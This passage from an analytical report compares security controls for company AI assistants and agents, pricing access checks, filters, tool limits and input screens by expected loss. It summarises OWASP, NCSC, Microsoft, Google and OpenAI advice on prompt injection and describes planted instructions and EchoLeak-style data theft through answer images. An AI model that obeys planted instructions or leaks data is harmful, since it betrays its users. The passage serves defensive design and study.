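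| An answer is out of date | 1,000 × €60 = €60,000 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| An answer is offensive | 10 × €500 = €5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| **Yearly cost of the control** | | €40,000 | €50,000 | €25,000 | €30,000 | €25,000 |

With no controls, the company expects to lose €415,000 a year. The output filter would prevent 60% of the first loss, 10% of the second and 90% of the last:

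€120,000 + €12,000 + €4,500 = €136,500.

The filter is worth €106,500 after its cost of €30,000, which puts it second among the five, behind the access check at €150,000. Once the company has installed the access check, only €10,000 of the loss from restricted files is left for the filter to reduce.

| Control | Value if bought first | Value after the access check | Value after the access check and tool limits |
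|---|---|---|---|
| Access check | €150,000 | | |
| Output filter | €106,500 | −€7,500 | −€18,300 |
| Tool limits | €76,000 | €76,000 | |
| Input screen | €37,500 | €37,500 | −€16,500 |
| Page reviews | €17,000 | €17,000 | €17,000 |

Page reviews initially rank last, but they keep their full value as other controls are added because no other control here addresses outdated answers. On these figures, the company should buy the access check first, then tool limits, then page reviews, and nothing else. It would spend €115,000 a year and still expect to lose €57,000.

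Changing the invented figures shows which of them matter. If the rented model came with an output filter that cost €5,000 a year to run, the filter would still be worth €6,700 after the access check and tool limits. The input screen would pay for itself at that stage only if planted instructions put more than €450,000 a year at risk before the tool limits, nearly four times the assumed figure. A company unsure of an estimate can therefore check whether the true value could plausibly fall on the other side of the break-even point.

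The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If they tend to fail in the same cases, later purchases are worth even less. Buying the best control one at a time can also go wrong when two controls work only as a pair. For example, labels that record where a text came from prevent nothing until a rule uses them, so the company should price the labels and the rule together.

### Where the frequencies come from

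A company's own logs are the best source for common failures such as outdated answers. Attacks are rarer, and public records of them are easy to misread. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published a new ranking of the ten main risks of language model applications in August 2026. According to Respan (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on the incidents and three quarters on a vote of practitioners.

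Prompt injection ranked first overall, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. An incident count reflects *f* × *s*, the failures that got past existing defences. A company that removed its tool limits because it had seen no thefts would be treating its incident count as *f*. OWASP's explanation is plausible, but a low count could also mean that few criminals have tried, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

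Respan reports the opposite pattern for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. This was the widest gap in the ranking. Ana's company should therefore be suspicious of a low guess for the cost of wrong answers, and could check it by asking the finance team how many claims it corrected last year.

### The Gordon–Loeb limit

The accounting researchers Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a general model of security spending in 2002. Let *v* be the probability of a breach with no spending, *L* the loss if it happens, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the probability that remains after the company spends *z*. The company chooses *z* to maximise

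[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*.

The best amount to spend is the amount at which one more euro prevents one euro of expected loss. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, that amount is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*.

The model covers a single period and assumes that risk falls smoothly as spending rises, with each extra euro reducing it by less than the one before. It also assumes that the company is indifferent to risk, so a 1% chance of losing €10 million counts the same as a certain loss of €100,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost €10 million should spend more. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a case that meets the general assumptions but justifies spending up to half the expected loss, so the 37% limit does not always hold.

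For Ana's company, 37% of €415,000 is about €153,000, which is more than the €115,000 cost of the three recommended controls. Page reviews cost €25,000, or 42% of the €60,000 expected loss they address, but they are still worth buying because they prevent €42,000 of that loss. The smooth curve doesn't fit here because half a review process would not give half the benefit. The 37% figure is useful as a warning that a budget is too large, but not for choosing which control to buy.

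### Running cheap checks first

Anthropic's cascade of classifiers saves money by giving only doubtful cases a second check. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a simpler version that a company could build around a rented model. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no judgement the developer chooses, such as whether a prompt is harmful.

They sent 970 prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. 720 were labeled "harmful", and the other 250 were harmless questions from a test of excessive refusal, such as how to choke an opponent in judo. One arrangement blocked every prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or more. The other blocked prompts scored at 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, it had Qwen write an answer, which Jev then scored.

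| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Prompts needing a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | none |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% | none |
| Input filter with selective review of answers | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | none |

Selective review did worse than simply raising the single filter's threshold (last row), which gave the same rate of wrongful refusals and let fewer harmful prompts through. The second check blocked 13 answers, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. It read each answer without the question, which may be why it blocked some harmless talk of violence.

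When Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned all three thresholds of the selective version, it answered 3.9% of harmful prompts at the same 4.0% refusal rate, slightly better than the single filter. They then chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The single filter and the selective version both answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones, and the tuned selective version sent nothing for review. It is therefore better to tune the first check before adding a second.

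The study did not measure delay or financial cost, and it used no retrieved documents or tools. It counted any reply without a refusal as an answer. In a sample of 40 such replies to harmful prompts, a co-author judged 34 to be harmful.

The expected-loss method can help choose between the stricter filter and selective review. Selective review answers 3.2 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and refuses 6.8 points fewer of the harmless ones. If half of all prompts are harmful, the stricter filter is better when a harmful answer costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the stricter filter is better only when a harmful answer costs more than about 21,000 times as much, or about €160,000 if each wrongful refusal costs €7.50. Real office questions sound far less dangerous than the test's harmless prompts, so the true break-even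 would be lower, but there is still little reason to use the stricter filter for a staff assistant.

### Three deployments

The same control can be worth more in one product than in another. The losses below are again invented, and the calculations use the costs and percentages from Ana's example unless stated otherwise.

| Failure | Public help bot | Read-only company search | Agent that can send and pay |
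|---|---|---|---|
| An employee sees a restricted file | €0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| The assistant obeys a planted instruction | €5,000 | €40,000 | €600,000 |
| The assistant takes a mistaken action | €0 | €0 | €100,000 |
| An answer is wrong or out of date | €90,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| An answer is offensive | €60,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |

**The public help bot** answers strangers from published pages. The company can protect private files at almost no cost by never putting them in the bot's index. Page reviews are worth €38,000 and an output filter €24,500. This is the only one of the three deployments where the filter is worth its cost, because the most likely harm is in the text of the answers. An input screen would be worth €7,500 without the filter but would lose money with it.

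Anonymous users can also increase costs with long or repeated requests. OWASP moved this risk from tenth place to sixth, and Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) recommends token limits and a hard cap on spending. Limiting the number of requests isn't enough, because one request to an agent can trigger many model calls.

**The company search assistant** has no tools that send or pay, so an access check comes first, at €150,000. The full set of tool limits would cost €50,000 to prevent €36,000 of loss. But EchoLeak could steal data without a sending tool, using only an image in the answer. Restricting only the addresses that the page can contact would save a net €31,000 if it cost €5,000 and stopped the same share of thefts. Page reviews add €17,000. An output filter and an input screen would each cost more than they save.

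**The agent that can send and pay** needs tool limits first because they are worth €550,000. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives an example of a rule that blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. Another stops the agent from emailing outsiders just after it has read data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves.

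The access check and page reviews are worth as much here as in the search assistant. The input screen is now worth its cost too. Tool limits still leave €60,000 of losses from planted instructions, and the screen halves them, saving €30,000, which is €7,500 more than it costs. The screen is worth more here than in Ana's assistant because the other controls leave larger losses, not because it works better.

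### Published advice on order

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre prioritizes enforced limits on actions over trying to keep hostile text away from the model. Next he puts measures that make attacks harder, such as marking untrusted text, and then monitoring. He expects attackers to need several tries, so a log of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

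He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The rule would protect Ana completely from the hotel's email but would also stop her assistant from paying the hotel's invoice, because the hotel has no right to make payments from her company's account.

OWASP similarly tells designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Citadelo, a security testing company, takes this to mean that filters should stay but have lower priority. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* also lists access checks before retrieval.

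Microsoft describes marking and detection first, but designs its products so that a successful injection should not harm customers. It compares this to the protections in ordinary software that stop a memory error from becoming a break-in. It accepts that requiring the user's approval, its last resort, makes a product less convenient. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

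Díaz and colleagues call fixed rules the first layer and model-based defences the second, and argue that neither is sufficient alone. Model-based defences include training on attacks, small guard models and models that predict whether a plan will end badly. In a later Google design, an agent that issues refunds signs each one with a key that never leaves secure hardware. A deceived agent can still sign a bad refund, so the company also needs to limit the amount.

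In March 2026 OpenAI likewise advised developers to limit the damage from successful manipulation. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because customers will sometimes deceive the worker. But OpenAI relies more heavily on the model. It reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse. For the rest, a check called Safe Url detects when information from the conversation is about to reach a third party, then either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent. OpenAI notes that this check does not guarantee that a web page is truthful.

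Little of this advice on order is based on measurement. David C argues from how language models process text and from the decade of break-ins that SQL injection caused. OWASP's ranking is based mostly on a vote, and Microsoft and Google describe their own practice. OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks its training stops or how many reach Safe Url. Controlled comparisons exist for narrower questions, such as Shen and colleagues' tests with revoked policies. These studies support particular controls for particular failures, but they rarely measure engineering, upkeep or reviewers' time, so they can't show how to divide a whole budget.

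### Enforced limits or a more robust model?

The sources disagree mainly about how far to rely on the model when strict limits make an assistant less useful. The Decoder reports that OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging" and expects to reduce the risk by finding attacks and countering them quickly. Díaz and colleagues partly agree, because fixed rules lack context and are hard to write for many possible actions. David C and OWASP respond that a developer can know what the assistant is able to do, even without knowing how the next attack will be worded.

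The expected-loss method shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose the paying agent handles 10,000 tasks a year, and each unfinished task costs €10. With the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, adding CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 13.4 percentage points. At that rate the company would lose 1,340 tasks, worth €13,400. If the model obeys 10% of planted instructions, roughly the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 in PromptArmor's office tests, and CaMeL stops them all, it pays for itself once attackers attempt more than

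€13,400 / 0.10 = €134,000

of harm a year. Seven attempts at €20,000 each would be enough. With a model that obeys only 1%, it would take 67 attempts. Better models therefore weaken the case for the strictest designs, unless companies respond by giving the models more money and data to handle.

The case for a narrow rule is much stronger. If a check against the supplier register wrongly delays 50 payments a year, and each delay costs €10 in lost work, the check costs €500 a year. Even with the model that obeys only 1% of attempts, three attempts a year to redirect a €20,000 payment would cause an expected loss of €600. OpenAI's own Safe Url is also a narrow rule, so the two sides disagree less in practice than their emphasis suggests.

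For some tasks, nobody has found a narrow rule that stops attacks without also blocking legitimate work. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wants or may be data theft. If Ana asks the assistant to email a contract summary to an outside lawyer, a ban on outside mail blocks her work, and a list of approved recipients helps only if the lawyer is already on it. For a new recipient, the company has to either interrupt Ana to ask for approval or trust the model, and the better choice depends on how sensitive the contract is.
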